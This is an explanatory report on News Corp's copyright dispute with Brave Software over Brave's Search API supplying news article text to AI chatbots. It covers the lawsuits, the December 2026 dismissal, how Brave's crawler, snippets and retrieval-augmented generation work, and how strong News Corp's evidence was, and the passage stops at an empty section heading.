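# News Corp's copyright case against Brave Software over articles supplied to AI companies

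## Who sued whom, and how did the case end?

*Brave Software v. News Corporation* was a copyright dispute in the US federal court for the Northern District of California. Brave runs a small search engine and sells other companies' software access to it. News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, objected above all to Brave's sales to makers of AI chatbots, which it believed were getting its articles through Brave and paying only Brave for them. Brave sued first, in March 2025, and the case stopped three months later so that the two sides could negotiate. Brave sued again in May 2026, and two News Corp companies responded in July with infringement claims against Brave. On 2 December 2026, both sides asked the court to end the whole case permanently. The court never ruled on whether Brave's use of the articles was lawful.

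Brave sued News Corporation (News Corp), a New York company led by Rupert Murdoch's family, and four companies it owns: Dow Jones & Company, which publishes The Wall Street Journal and Barron's; NYP Holdings, the parent of the New York Post; News Corp UK & Ireland; and News Pty Limited, an Australian company. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings own the copyrights at issue, so those two companies, not their parent, later brought claims against Brave. Press reports mostly call the whole group "News Corp", and the distinction matters only when describing what each company gave up.

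Brave Software, a San Francisco company, first became known for a web browser that blocks advertising. Its founder and chief executive is Brendan Eich. In 2021 it bought a company called Tailcat, and in June 2022, after a year of public testing, it released Brave Search, a search engine built on Tailcat's technology. Like any search engine, Brave Search needs a crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, and a search index, a database of the copied and analysed pages that the engine uses to answer queries. Brave also lets other companies' software query that index through a paid service called the Search API.

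In its first court filing, Brave Software (2025) said it had less than 1% of the search market, compared with nearly 90% for Google. It also described itself as one of only three American companies, with Google and Microsoft, to have built search technology at scale. Brave argued that it was small enough to bully and that nobody could replace it if it failed.

News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) describes a joint letter that seventeen newspaper publishers, including Dow Jones, sent Eich about his browser in April 2016. Brave had announced that it would remove the ads from publishers' pages and sell its own in their place, offering the publishers a share of the proceeds in Bitcoin. As far as News Corp knows, Brave has since abandoned the plan.

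### The demand letter of 27 February 2025

The dispute proper began on 27 February 2025, when lawyers for News Corp sent Eich another letter. This was a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that the recipient stop conduct the sender considers unlawful and warns that a lawsuit may follow. News Corp accused Brave of infringing copyright by copying articles with crawlers that did not identify themselves and then selling excerpts and summaries to AI companies. It also accused Brave of breaking the terms of service on News Corp's websites, which is a matter of contract. Stempel (2025), reporting for Reuters, quoted the publisher's description of Brave's business as "widescale theft of intellectual property".

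News Corp wanted Brave to stop, and to pay for all its past use and sale of the content. It also wanted information, which Brave supposed was for working out how much to ask for. Brave Software later set out the five requests for the court:

- a list of the AI firms that had obtained News Corp's content through the Search API and, separately, through the Summarizer, Brave's feature that writes an answer from search results;
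- the names and network addresses under which Brave's crawlers visited News Corp's websites;
- any policies or technical specifications that limited how much of a page Brave packed into "alternate snippets", the additional excerpts that it returned to chatbots but did not show to people searching;
- the commercial terms on which customers reached News Corp's websites through the Search API, including any restrictions on making new content out of the material;
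- the number of people to whom Brave had provided summaries that incorporated text from News Corp's articles.

Brave called the requests unduly burdensome. News Corp could have used the crawlers' addresses to search its server logs for Brave's visits and block further ones. It could have used the customer list and the number of readers as a starting point for a licence fee or, failing that, for a damages claim.

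News Corp gave Brave 14 days from receipt to agree. It also mentioned a lawsuit that Dow Jones and NYP Holdings had brought in October 2024 against Perplexity, an AI search company and one of Brave's customers. The publishers in that case were seeking statutory damages, which US copyright law lets an owner claim without proving its loss. Brave took the reference as a threat and spoke of "company-killing" damages. It estimated that the News Corp companies owned thousands of registered works, "if not tens of thousands". At $150,000 a work, the legal maximum and available only for wilful infringement, damages for ten thousand works would be $1.5 billion.

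### The first Brave suit

According to News Corp, Brave did not reply to the letter. On 12 March 2025, thirteen days after the letter's date, Brave sued all five companies in San Francisco. The court assigned the case, 3:25-cv-02503, to Judge Charles R. Breyer, according to Law360's docket page *Brave Software, Inc. v. News Corporation* (2025).

Brave, the accused party, sued for a declaratory judgment, a ruling in which a court states the parties' rights. Without that option, a company threatened with a lawsuit would have to wait for the other side to sue, and if it was in the wrong, its liability would grow in the meantime. US law allows the company to sue first if there is an actual dispute rather than a hypothetical one, and Brave offered the letter as proof of one. Suing first also gives a party the first choice of court. Brave chose its home district, whereas Dow Jones and NYP Holdings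 had sued Perplexity in New York, where they have their headquarters.

Brave Software asked for three declarations. The first was that it had not infringed, because its use of the articles was fair use. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges decide it by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. The second declaration was that News Corp had committed copyright misuse, meaning that it was using its copyrights to control things that copyright does not cover. A finding of misuse would have stopped the publishers from enforcing their copyrights against Brave over the disputed conduct, even if that conduct was not fair use. The third was that Brave had broken no contract. Brave argued that it had never agreed to the websites' terms of service and that federal copyright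 law overrode them anyway. It also asked for its legal costs and a jury trial.

News Corp believes that in March 2025 Brave began excluding from its search results every web domain it had identified as News Corp's. The publisher's lawyers called this an attempt to limit damages during the litigation, and pointed out that Brave had never promised to make the change permanent or to stop copying the same articles from other sites. They alleged all of this "on information and belief", meaning that News Corp thought it was true but had not been able to confirm it. It is also possible that Brave was simply complying, at least for the time being, with News Corp's demand that it stop crawling its websites. Either way, most of the infringement that News Corp could hope to be paid for happened before March 2025.

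### The failed talks

The first Brave suit lasted just under three months. In Brave Software and News Corp's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2025), dated 9 June, lawyers for both sides agreed to drop all of Brave's claims, with each side paying its own costs and lawyers. Judge Breyer signed the order the next day. Brave gave up very little, because a dismissal "without prejudice" allowed it to bring the same claims again. News Corp had not yet made any claims in court and remained free to bring its own.

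The pause was meant to give the two sides time to negotiate a licence. The known details of the talks come from News Corp, which had good reason to present itself as the patient party. It told the court in July 2026 that it had agreed to the dismissal so that the two sides could work out a "mutually acceptable market-based agreement", that it had negotiated in good faith, and that it had come to believe it had a deal before "Brave walked away". Its lawyers said in one passage that the talks lasted nearly a year and in another that they lasted over a year. The first figure fits the time between the two suits, which was a little more than eleven months, while the second is right only if it includes contacts from the months before the June dismissal.

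News Corp didn't give a price in this account or identify the term on which the talks broke down. In the same document, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings sued Brave for infringement but not for breach of contract, which would have been an obvious claim to add if there had been a signed contract or anything close to one. So "believed they had a deal" most likely means that the negotiators had settled the main terms, or that News Corp thought they had, and that Brave never committed itself. This is an inference from what the lawyers left out, and it doesn't establish who was at fault for the failure.

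Brave covered the same period in its second complaint, and News Corp's paragraph-by-paragraph answer shows roughly where the two sides agreed. News Corp admitted that the parties had exchanged communications, had jointly dismissed the first case in June 2025, and had not resolved their dispute. It denied nearly everything else Brave had alleged about those events and said it did not know why Brave had sued again. Lawyers routinely answer complaints this way, so the denials do not show how much the two accounts differed.

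### The second Brave suit and the counterclaims

On 19 May 2026 Brave sued the same five companies again, without warning according to News Corp. It attached the same letter of February 2025 and asked for the same three declarations. The new case, number 4:26-cv-04758, went to Judge Jon S. Tigar in Oakland. Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026) covered it the following day as a new lawsuit.

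Some later accounts confused the sequence of events. Stempel (2026), again for Reuters, wrote that Brave had "filed a revised complaint" in May 2026. A revised complaint changes the claims in a case that is still running, but Brave's first suit had ended in June 2025. The second suit had its own number and judge, and the defendants had to answer it from the beginning. Some of the confusion may come from different ways of counting the suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright litigation, counts them as one case, while noting that Brave refiled it. Tani (2026), in *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*, wrote that Brave sued News Corp "in February". News Corp sent its letter in February 2025, and Brave filed its suits in March 2025 and May 2026.

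News Corp, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings filed their answer on 21 July 2026. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings also filed counterclaims, which are claims a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case. News Corp stressed that it had "refrained from filing suit" until then. Once Brave had sued, the publishers had little choice but to bring their claims, because a defendant in federal court must generally raise any claim arising from the same events as part of the same case or lose it.

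The counterclaims came in two counts, both for copyright infringement. One was about the copying of articles into Brave's systems, the other about what came out of those systems to paying customers. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings asked for:

- an order forbidding further copying;
- the destruction of any index or database that Brave could not show to be free of their articles;
- statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each infringement, along with their actual losses, Brave's profits and their legal fees.

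They sought damages for the period when Brave was taking articles from their own websites. For the period after March 2025, they mainly wanted the court order, plus damages for any copying they could show had continued.

Before the 21 July filing, the case concerned only a declaration. The worst Brave faced was the judge refusing to grant one, and News Corp would have had to bring its own case to collect anything. After the filing, a jury in the same case could have found Brave liable and set damages. Both sides had asked for a jury trial. News Corp said the central question was whether the copying and resale of its articles was fair use. Fair use was also the main question for Brave, though it disputed almost all of News Corp's description of its business. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, called Brave's people "content crooks and brand brigands" in a public statement that Tani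 reported.

The British and Australian companies did not join the answer. On the same day, they filed a separate motion asking Judge Tigar to dismiss Brave's complaint against them. Brave had anticipated a possible objection that a California court had no jurisdiction over these companies. Its first complaint argued that a federal rule gave the court jurisdiction based on their contacts with the United States as a whole. This was a side issue for AI and copyright, but it affected how useful a victory would be to Brave. A declaration that bound only the three American companies would have left the London publishers of The Times and The Sun free to raise the same complaint again.

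### The dismissal of December 2026

Other newspapers sued Brave in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave over AI scraping*, named them as The New York Times, the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel. A month after that report, on Wednesday 2 December 2026, Brave and News Corp jointly asked the court to dismiss all claims and counterclaims with prejudice, according to Katz (2026), in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*. The court closed the case the next day, according to a Japanese trade report by 久遠 (2026), *ニューズ・コープとBrave、AI向け記事収集めぐる著作権訴訟を取り下げ*.

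The companies have not disclosed their terms. 久遠 noted that nobody outside the companies knows whether the agreement includes a payment or a licence. Outsiders also don't know whether Brave can put News Corp's websites back into its search index, whether it can pass their text on to AI companies, or whether it has to delete the copies it already holds. Spokespeople for both sides had not commented when the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported the settlement on 4 December in *新闻集团与Brave达成AI新闻抓取版权和解* (2026).

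A dismissal "with prejudice" bars the parties from bringing the same claims again. In June 2025 the two sides had kept their claims alive because they had not yet reached a deal. Eighteen months later they gave those claims up, which suggests they had reached one. It is much harder to guess who compensated whom, and in what form. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings abandoned a claim for very large damages, which publishers seldom do without getting something in return. But Brave also gave up the chance of a ruling that would have protected its whole business, when four other newspapers had just sued it.

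The dismissal's effect on past claims is fairly definite. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings cannot sue Brave again over the copying they complained of in July 2026, and Brave cannot ask a third time for the declarations it sought in March 2025 and May 2026. The effect on future copying is less certain, because courts usually treat infringement after a case has ended as a new claim. If Brave crawled wsj.com next year and sold the text, the dismissal alone would probably not protect it, but a licence or a promise by News Corp not to sue would. It is also unclear how far the dismissal restricts the British and Australian companies, which had made no claims of their own against Brave. Lawyers normally deal with such gaps in the private agreement, but this one is secret.

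The dismissal has no legal force for anyone else and sets no precedent, because the court decided nothing about fair use. The lack of a ruling may matter less to other publishers and search companies than they would think, since a ruling from Judge Tigar would not have bound other judges, even in his own district. They could have adopted his reasoning or ignored it. Only a decision on appeal, by the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court, would have bound them.

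## What does Brave sell to AI companies, and how does it work?

A language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, learns from text that its developer collected before a certain date, so on its own it can't answer questions about this morning's news. Brave sells AI companies a service that fills this gap, and News Corp objected to it. An AI company's software sends Brave a search query, and Brave returns passages from web pages for the model to use in its reply.

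### From a news article to a chatbot's answer

Suppose the New York Post published a free-to-read article about a bridge closure in January 2025. Brave's crawler would first have to find the page. Crawlers mostly find pages by following links, but people who use Brave's browser can also help by turning on an option called the Web Discovery Project, which contributes data anonymously. Brave says on its help page that this data partly powers the crawler.

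The crawler then downloaded the page, and Brave analysed it and added it to the search index. Brave's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025) says that the company indexes only pages open to every internet user, and never anything available only behind a paywall or login. News Corp believes that Brave stored complete copies of its articles so that Brave could return whichever passages it chose in response to a query.

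Brave probably works from copies of web pages it already holds, judging by its description of a newer product, LLM Context. At the product's launch, Brave (2026) explained that when a query arrives, the system finds the best pages, converts each page's raw code into chunks of text, and ranks the chunks. In nine cases out of ten, this adds less than 130 milliseconds to an ordinary search. Downloading twenty pages afresh from their publishers would usually take longer.

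If someone asks a chatbot when the bridge will reopen, the chatbot's software turns the question into a search query and sends it to Brave through the Search API. Brave ranks the matching pages, and an AI model picks out the text on each page most relevant to the query. Questions about the reopening date and the cost of repairs could therefore produce different excerpts from the same article. According to Brave's complaint, a person using Brave Search saw one excerpt per website, while a chatbot could receive up to five. The additional excerpts were the "alternate snippets" News Corp had asked about in its letter.

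Brave and News Corp gave very different figures for the length of these excerpts. Brave said each was limited to 300 characters, or about 50 words, and made up less than 1% of the source on average. News Corp said that before March 2025 each extra-alternate snippet contained 150 to 260 words, and that Brave returned up to five per search result. Five excerpts would give a chatbot at most about 250 words of an article by Brave's figures, but up to 1,300 by News Corp's, which is more than many news articles contain.

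Plagiarism Today's *Is Brave Selling Your Site's Content to Train AIs?* recounts that the range of 150 to 260 words had already appeared in July 2023, when a developer named Alex Ivanovs tested the API. That range may have been the total for a page rather than the length of one snippet, since five snippets at Brave's limit come to almost the same number. Brave may also have shortened its snippets after 2023. The court never had to decide which figure was right.

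In the last step, the chatbot's software puts the passages and the user's question into the model's input, and the model uses both to write a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Brave can also do this step itself, through its Summarizer.

RAG differs from training, although both involve giving articles to a language model. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. The model then works without the text. RAG doesn't change those numbers. The model uses the bridge article for one reply, and the software has to supply the passages again when the next person asks.

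This affects what a publisher can sell and what it can take back. An AI company could pay once for an archive to train on, but it needs continuing access to fresh articles for RAG. If Brave deletes the bridge article from its index, chatbots stop receiving it from Brave, but the article is hard to remove from a model that has trained on it. Most of the dispute concerned RAG, but for some years Brave also offered customers a plan for training, which caused Brave's first public argument over copyright.

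### Why publishers could not block Brave alone

A crawler normally gives a name, called its user agent, when it requests a page. Website owners use these names in a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that each crawler may visit. But a crawler can ignore the file or give a false name. Google warns that other crawlers often use the name of its crawler, Googlebot.

Robots.txt controls crawling but doesn't reliably control indexing, because a search engine can find a page's address through links elsewhere and list it without visiting the page. To keep a page out of search results, the owner adds a "noindex" tag to the page's code. The crawler has to download the page to see the tag, so noindex can't stop the crawler from making the first copy. According to Brave's help page, a site owner who adds the tag has to wait for Brave to fetch the page again before it disappears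 from the results.

Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself by a name of its own. Brave says this is because some websites allow only Google to crawl them, and it must avoid such discrimination. Instead of seeking separate permission, Brave relies on the permission websites give Google, and says its crawler will stay away from any page that Googlebot is barred from. In 2023, Brave responded to criticism by saying that its crawler respected robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Browser Under Fire For Alleged Sale Of Copyrighted Data*. That was true only in the sense that the crawler obeyed the rules addressed to Googlebot, since publishers had no way to write a rule for Brave.

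To keep Brave out, a publisher also had to keep Google out and lose the visitors Google sends. A noindex tag addressed to all search engines would have the same effect. Putting every article behind a paywall would work if Brave kept to its stated policy, but a newspaper that relies on advertising would lose most of its readers. A publisher could block Brave's network addresses only if it knew them, and News Corp had to ask for them in its letter.

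Someone who worked for a large publisher raised the problem on Brave's community forum, in a thread called *Stop website being shown in Brave search*. The publisher already set separate rules for Google, Bing and the Russian search engine Yandex, and wanted to do the same for Brave. Another user replied, "If you want to block brave you must also block googlebot."

Brave's reason for crawling anonymously is a serious one for a new search engine. It told Ivanovs in 2023 that it lacked the resources to contact every website owner who admitted only Google's crawler. An index with large gaps would have been hard to sell. Plagiarism Today, a website about copyright and plagiarism, answered that owners are entitled to make that choice about their own servers, however unfair it may be to Brave. The argument for anonymity is also weaker for the Search API than for the public search engine. Publishers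 usually admit Googlebot to get visitors from Google. Brave treated that permission as enough to copy their pages for a different purpose, supplying text to chatbots whose users might never visit the publishers' websites.

News Corp's lawyers wrote that Brave "masks" its crawlers "by its own public admission". Brave has admitted only that it doesn't advertise a distinct name for its crawler. It hasn't said that the crawler pretends to be Google's. Either way, it would be hard for a publisher to identify Brave in its server logs.

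Some evidence suggests that Brave doesn't always crawl anonymously. Known Agents' *What Is Bravebot?*, an entry in a directory of web crawlers, lists a user agent called "Bravebot" that includes a link to Brave's help page, and reports that 1% of the thousand most popular websites block it. Brave may have begun to identify itself on some visits, or another program may be using the name. On 21 July 2026, News Corp was still citing Brave's help page as proof of anonymous crawling.

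### What the Search API cost, and what it costs now

Brave launched the Search API in May 2023 with three kinds of paid plan, each in a cheaper and a more expensive version. The more expensive versions allowed 50 queries a second instead of 20, removed the monthly limit of 20 million queries, and added more detailed data about pages. Neowin's *Brave Search API is now open for use by companies and developers* printed the full price list. By November 2026, the price list in Brave's *Getting started* had two main plans, Search and Answers.

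| Plan | Price per 1,000 queries | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Search (2023) | $3 or $5 | Search results with ordinary snippets |
| Data for AI (2023) | $5 or $9 | The same, plus extra-alternate snippets, for use in AI answers |
| Data with storage rights (2023) | $26 or $45 | The same as Data for AI, plus permission to store the results and train models on them |
| Search (2026) | $5 | All types of search results, including LLM Context |
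| Answers (2026) | $4, plus $5 per million tokens read or written | A finished answer written by a language model |

In 2023, customers paid two to four dollars more per thousand queries for the additional excerpts and the right to use them in a chatbot. Permission to keep the results and train on them raised that price about fivefold. The underlying search was the same, so most of the price of the most expensive plan was for permission to do more with the output.

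The Summarizer began in March 2023 as a feature for people using Brave Search. News Corp quoted Brave's announcement, which describes two kinds of summary. One combines several sources into an answer at the top of the results page. The other replaces the snippet under a single result with a summary of that page, and Brave's example of such a page was a press article. Brave now calls the feature AI Answers and offers companies a similar feature through its Answers plan.

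A single answer can draw on many pages. In 2025 Search Engine Journal reported Brave's figures for AI Grounding, which appears to be the forerunner of the Answers plan. In a test on factual questions, the system could answer more than half with one search, but across all the questions it averaged seven searches and 210 pages per answer. Probably few of those pages appeared as links that a reader could click.

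LLM Context, launched in February 2026, returns much more text than the old snippets. Brave's *Service APIs* advertises "actual page content", including text, tables and code, with "no scraping needed". The customer sets the amount in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. According to Brave's technical documentation, a request returns about 8,192 tokens by default and 32,768 at most. A single page can supply up to 4,096 tokens by default, or 8,192 if the customer raises the limit.

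A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so the default limit for one page is about 3,000 words, enough to fit most newspaper articles in full. Brave's ranking system may still select only the relevant parts of an article, but the length limit no longer forces it to, as a cap of five 300-character snippets would have. Brave charges half a cent per request. If Brave removed News Corp's websites from its results in March 2025, as News Corp believes, LLM Context came out too late to have supplied many of their articles. It matters more for publishers whose websites stayed in the index, such as The New York Times.

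Brave has tried to show that this material makes chatbots' answers better. It collected answers to 1,500 real search queries from its own chatbot, Ask Brave, and from four competitors, and had two of Anthropic's Claude models judge them in pairs. Ask Brave runs on Qwen3, a freely available Chinese model that Brave considers weaker than its competitors' models. Ask Brave came second to Grok in November 2025 and first when Brave repeated the test in June 2026. Brave concluded that the quality of the retrieved text probably matters more than the model. The test can't establish that, because it compared whole products that differed in more than their search results. PPC Land's *Brave's $5 search API wins AI answer test as Perplexity finishes last* (2026) pointed out that Brave publishes the scores to sell the API. If Brave is right, though, its results are also fairly good evidence that the web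 pages it retrieves are valuable.

### The 2023 argument over "storage rights"

Ivanovs published his article on the website Stack Diary on 16 July 2023, two months after the API's launch. He complained that Brave sold other people's writing to AI developers and granted them "rights" to it. Brave's price list described the most expensive plan as allowing customers to "cache/store data to train AI models", and much of that data was text Brave had copied from websites. Ivanovs later ran the same search on the public results page and through the API. The page returned about 500 words of text and the API returned 1,612.

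Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, replied that the company was selling rights to "the output of the API request" and not to any content, "copyrighted or not". A longer version of the reply appears in a discussion that the user Daniel19 started on Brave's forum. Brave argued there that it was entitled to charge for its search results and set terms for their use. It said that the text was always an excerpt chosen to fit the query, that Brave always named the source, and that all of this was standard for a search engine.

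Pujol's distinction is partly right. Brave finds and ranks the pages, and it can decide what customers may do with the resulting list. But each response also contains sentences that journalists wrote. Brave can promise not to object if a customer trains a model on those sentences, but it can't promise that on behalf of the newspaper that owns them. For this reason, News Corp called the reply "a sleight of hand".

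By October 2025, Brave stated in its *FAQ* that the API "does not grant any rights to third-party content". Customers who opened the listed pages had to comply with the publishers' copyright terms. Brave also advised anyone who wanted to train a model to buy a plan with storage rights, which let them keep "the entire output of the API". So a customer could pay up to $45 per thousand queries and still need permission from every publisher whose text was in the results, unless fair use or some other exception applied.

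At least one customer found this confusing. In *Data w/ Storage Rights TOS*, oumi-balerion wrote on behalf of a team that wanted to build a dataset for open-source models, and said the plan's name seemed to imply "we can do what we want with it". The terms of service didn't explain whether the team could train on the web pages and release the data publicly, so the user asked Brave.

The plan is missing from the current price list, and Brave seems to have dropped it in the reorganisation of February 2026. Brave's *Terms of service* now forbid customers to store search results or build a database from them, except for the temporary storage their software needs to run. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* similarly bar customers from training any AI model on Bing's output. However, Brave still negotiates private contracts with large customers, and *Brave's New World*, a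 2026 MediaPost article based on an interview with the head of Brave's search advertising, lists model training among the API's uses. It isn't publicly known whether any of those contracts allow training.

### How large the business is

Plagiarism Today put Brave's index at more than 8 billion pages in 2023. By February 2026 the index held 40 billion, according to Brave (2026), which said it was adding or refreshing over 100 million pages a day. Brave also reported "billions of weekly API calls" and thousands of new users every day. It said it supplied search data to "most of the top-10 LLMs" (large language models), and that some relied on no other search index.

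Brave didn't name those models. In its 2025 complaint, it had identified Cohere, Mistral AI, Perplexity and You.com as customers. JP Schmetz, the advertising chief MediaPost interviewed, listed Cohere, Mistral and Snowflake, a data-storage company. Anthropic may be another customer. Willison (2025) wrote in *7th May 2025*, an entry on his software blog, that Anthropic's web search was "presumably still powered by Brave", but this is an informed guess. Brave also has many small customers. According to MediaPost, nearly 700,000 users of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, had chosen Brave's API as their main search tool.

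Brave benefited from having few competitors. Microsoft closed Bing's public search API in August 2025, and Google later sued SerpApi, which copies and resells Google's results. Brave responded by calling its own API "the only viable option" for makers of AI apps. This was an exaggeration because Microsoft still offers Bing results to AI developers through its Grounding service, but developers who wanted an independent index had few alternatives.

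Revenue is hard to estimate from the number of calls. Schmetz gave MediaPost a lower figure of several billion queries a month, and it isn't clear whether he was counting the same thing. At the list price of $5 per thousand, even two billion calls a week would bring in about $520 million a year, five times the highest available estimate of the whole company's 2025 revenue. Large customers probably pay much less than the list price, and small ones get $5 of free credit a month, enough for about a thousand searches.

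The revenue estimates come from outside the company. Sacra's *Brave*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates revenue of $20 million in 2022 and growth of 30% in 2023, which implies $26 million. It has no estimate for 2024, but estimates that Brave reached $100 million in annualized revenue in March 2025. An annualized figure usually projects revenue from a short period, often one month, over a year, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier two. News Corp used the same numbers in its counterclaims, citing the technology publication The Information for the March 2025 figure. Schmetz described the company's annualized revenue in 2026 only as "nine-figure", which means at least $100 million.

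News Corp inferred that sales of publishers' content to AI companies had driven the increase in revenue. It alleged this on information and belief, arguing that Brave's browser was growing too slowly to account for the money. The timing is consistent with this, since the API launched in May 2023, shortly before revenue began to rise sharply. But the browser was growing faster than News Corp suggested, from about 57 million monthly users in early 2023, according to the counterclaims, to 101 million in September 2025, according to Sacra. Advertising may also have contributed, since Schmetz said that revenue from search ads rose fivefold during 2025.

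It is difficult to choose between these explanations because most of the advertising growth Schmetz described, and much of the API growth Brave announced in February 2026, must have come after March 2025, when Brave had already reached $100 million by Sacra's estimate. Brave has published a chart of API growth since early 2024, but it shows only relative growth, and the company hasn't disclosed how its revenue divides between the API, advertising and subscriptions. Even a complete breakdown wouldn't show how much of the API's income depended on journalism, since customers also use it to look up code, products and local businesses.

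## What did News Corp accuse Brave of, and what was its evidence?

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings accused Brave of infringing their copyrights by copying their articles into its search index and by delivering text from those articles to paying customers. As evidence of the deliveries, they described a few results from Brave's Search API. Before March 2025, the API had returned between 120 and 215 words from each of three articles, and almost all of one New York Post article. These results are good evidence that Brave sold journalists' sentences word for word, which it had already more or less admitted, but much weaker evidence of how much text customers usually received or what they did with it.

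### The two claims

News Corp's lawyers divided Brave's conduct into an "input stage" and an "output stage". They alleged that at the input stage, Brave's crawlers copied as many Wall Street Journal and New York Post articles as they could reach, and Brave stored the copies in the index behind its business products. The lawyers counted each copy as an infringement in itself. If a court had agreed, Brave would have been liable even for articles that no customer received.

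At the output stage, Brave allegedly used the stored copies to produce extra-alternate snippets and Summarizer answers for business customers. News Corp objected to word-for-word excerpts, summaries, abridgements and anything else Brave derived from the articles. The excerpts were easier to challenge because copyright protects a journalist's wording and arrangement of a story but not the facts in it, so a summary infringes only if it takes some of that expression. The counterclaims describe at length how reporters and editors craft a "lede", the opening of a news story, perhaps because an excerpt is harder to treat as a bare report of facts when more creative choices went into it.

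Brave could hardly deny copying at the input stage, since a search engine can't return text from a page it has never copied. But it could argue that every search engine makes such copies and that courts had long allowed them. News Corp had a stronger argument about the outputs, because Brave was selling the text itself, but to win on that point it needed evidence of what the API had returned.

News Corp confined both claims to Brave's sales to businesses. It told the court that it had never objected to "lawful search engine activity", by which it meant crawling that website owners can block and showing excerpts of about 50 words next to a link. It did not object to Brave Search when it launched, even though Brave's crawler was already anonymous. In August 2026, Robert Thomson repeated that the claims "focus on their data for AI products", according to Michael West Media's *‘Kleptomaniacs’*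 (2026).

News Corp's counterclaims were narrower than its letter of February 2025, in which it had also made a contract claim and complained that Brave's summaries drew readers away from its websites. Brave's first complaint had centred on a warning that copyright holders could use News Corp's reading of the law to "eliminate search engines". The narrower counterclaims made that warning less convincing. News Corp also gave up little by narrowing its claims, because it wanted to sell licences to AI companies itself.

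Dow Jones and NYP Holdings relied on copyright registrations for The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, listed in four appendices. They cited none for Barron's, although one of their examples was a Barron's article. That example could help show how the API worked, but Dow Jones was not asking for payment for it.

### The examples from the API

The longest of the three excerpts News Corp measured was about 215 words from a New York Post article. The API returned about 140 words from the Barron's article and about 120 from one in The Wall Street Journal. News Corp counted only text that matched the original word for word. It also said that the API had returned several paragraphs from other publishers' articles, and that in July 2026 Brave was still supplying text from The New York Times and The Washington Post.

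The most striking example was a Post article that, according to News Corp, the API reproduced in its entirety "with minimal changes". News Corp's written allegations don't give the article's length. A 200-word article would fit inside five snippets of the size Brave described, but if it ran to 600 words, Brave's account of its own limits was wrong. This may be the same article from which the API returned 215 words. The New York Times later did give the length for a test of its own, in which the API returned 1,291 of a story's 1,295 words, according to *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

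The Post's website is mostly free to read, while The Wall Street Journal and Barron's keep most of their articles behind paywalls. Brave maintained that it never indexed paywalled text. The shorter excerpts from the Journal and Barron's would fit that account, because subscription websites often show the first few sentences of an article to everyone. But three articles are too few to establish a pattern, and News Corp did not explain where on the web Brave had found them. News Corp did not accuse Brave of breaking through a paywall in either of its claims.

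News Corp also left out the queries that produced these results. Brave selects excerpts to match the query, so someone who pasted an article's headline would probably get more of that article than someone who asked a general question about the same event. A tester could also run several queries, collect different passages, and piece together most of the text. News Corp did not report how many searches it ran to get its examples or how it chose them.

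News Corp called the examples "the ordinary output" of Brave's product, sold "at scale". This is plausible as a description of the format, because the API is an automated service and Brave had acknowledged in its 2025 complaint that snippets were verbatim. But the examples don't show how much text the API usually returned. To estimate that, News Corp would have needed a random sample of its articles and a set of queries that real customers had sent, and only Brave or its customers could have supplied the queries.

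News Corp offered even less evidence about Brave's customers. It named Perplexity, Cohere and Mistral as companies that "could obtain" its articles through Brave, and elsewhere in the same document it said that Brave's customers "have used" its content. But it quoted no chatbot reply containing text obtained through Brave, and named no company that had turned down a licence because Brave was cheaper.

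Such gaps are normal early in a lawsuit. A party's first filing has to make plausible allegations but doesn't have to prove them, and the party can later demand the other side's records. News Corp had sought some of these records since February 2025, when it wrote to Brave asking which AI firms had received News Corp articles. The December 2026 dismissal that Katz reported came before a jury could weigh the evidence.

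### How much of an article Brave returned

According to Brave, an extra-alternate snippet is at most 300 characters, while News Corp put it at 150 to 260 words. Both figures may describe the same output if News Corp's range is the total from one page. But News Corp also alleged that the API returned "up to five such snippets for each search result", which, taken literally, means up to five excerpts of 150 to 260 words each.

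The table applies these readings to an 800-word article, a plausible length for a news story. The percentages are calculated from the two sides' figures and do not appear in their filings. They assume six characters per word, including the space, and no overlap between excerpts.

| Reading | Words from one article | Share of an 800-word article |
|---|---|---|
| One snippet at Brave's limit | 50 | 6% |
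| Five snippets at Brave's limit | 250 | 31% |
| News Corp's range as the total for a page | 150 to 260 | 19% to 33% |
| News Corp's range for each of five snippets | 750 to 1,300 | 94% to the whole article |

News Corp's own examples favour the lower reading of its range. All three measured excerpts totalled fewer than 250 words, and those from Barron's and The Wall Street Journal totalled fewer than 150, the bottom of the range. In their introduction, News Corp's lawyers wrote of snippets of "up to approximately 250 words", about five times the traditional length, which is also the combined length of five traditional snippets. News Corp may have taken its range from Ivanovs's 2023 article, which its lawyers cited, instead of measuring it. Only the Post article that was returned in full might favour the higher reading, depending on its length.

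If the lower reading is right, the two sides roughly agreed on how much text Brave delivered and disagreed mainly about how to describe it. Brave said its snippets averaged less than 1% of the source, which was misleading for news. A 300-character snippet is less than 1% of a page only if the page has more than 30,000 characters, or about 5,000 words, the length of a long magazine feature. Five snippets of that length would together stay below 1% only on a page of more than 25,000 words.

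Brave's average could still be correct. Many snippets may be much shorter than the limit, or Brave may have measured them against everything on a page, including menus, readers' comments and code. Brave didn't explain its method in the complaint. But an average across all kinds of web pages is a poor guide to news articles. A chatbot that received five full snippets from an 800-word story had nearly a third of it.

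None of this affected the input claim, which concerned copies of whole pages. Under that claim, a shorter snippet would have been no defence.

### What News Corp asked the court to order

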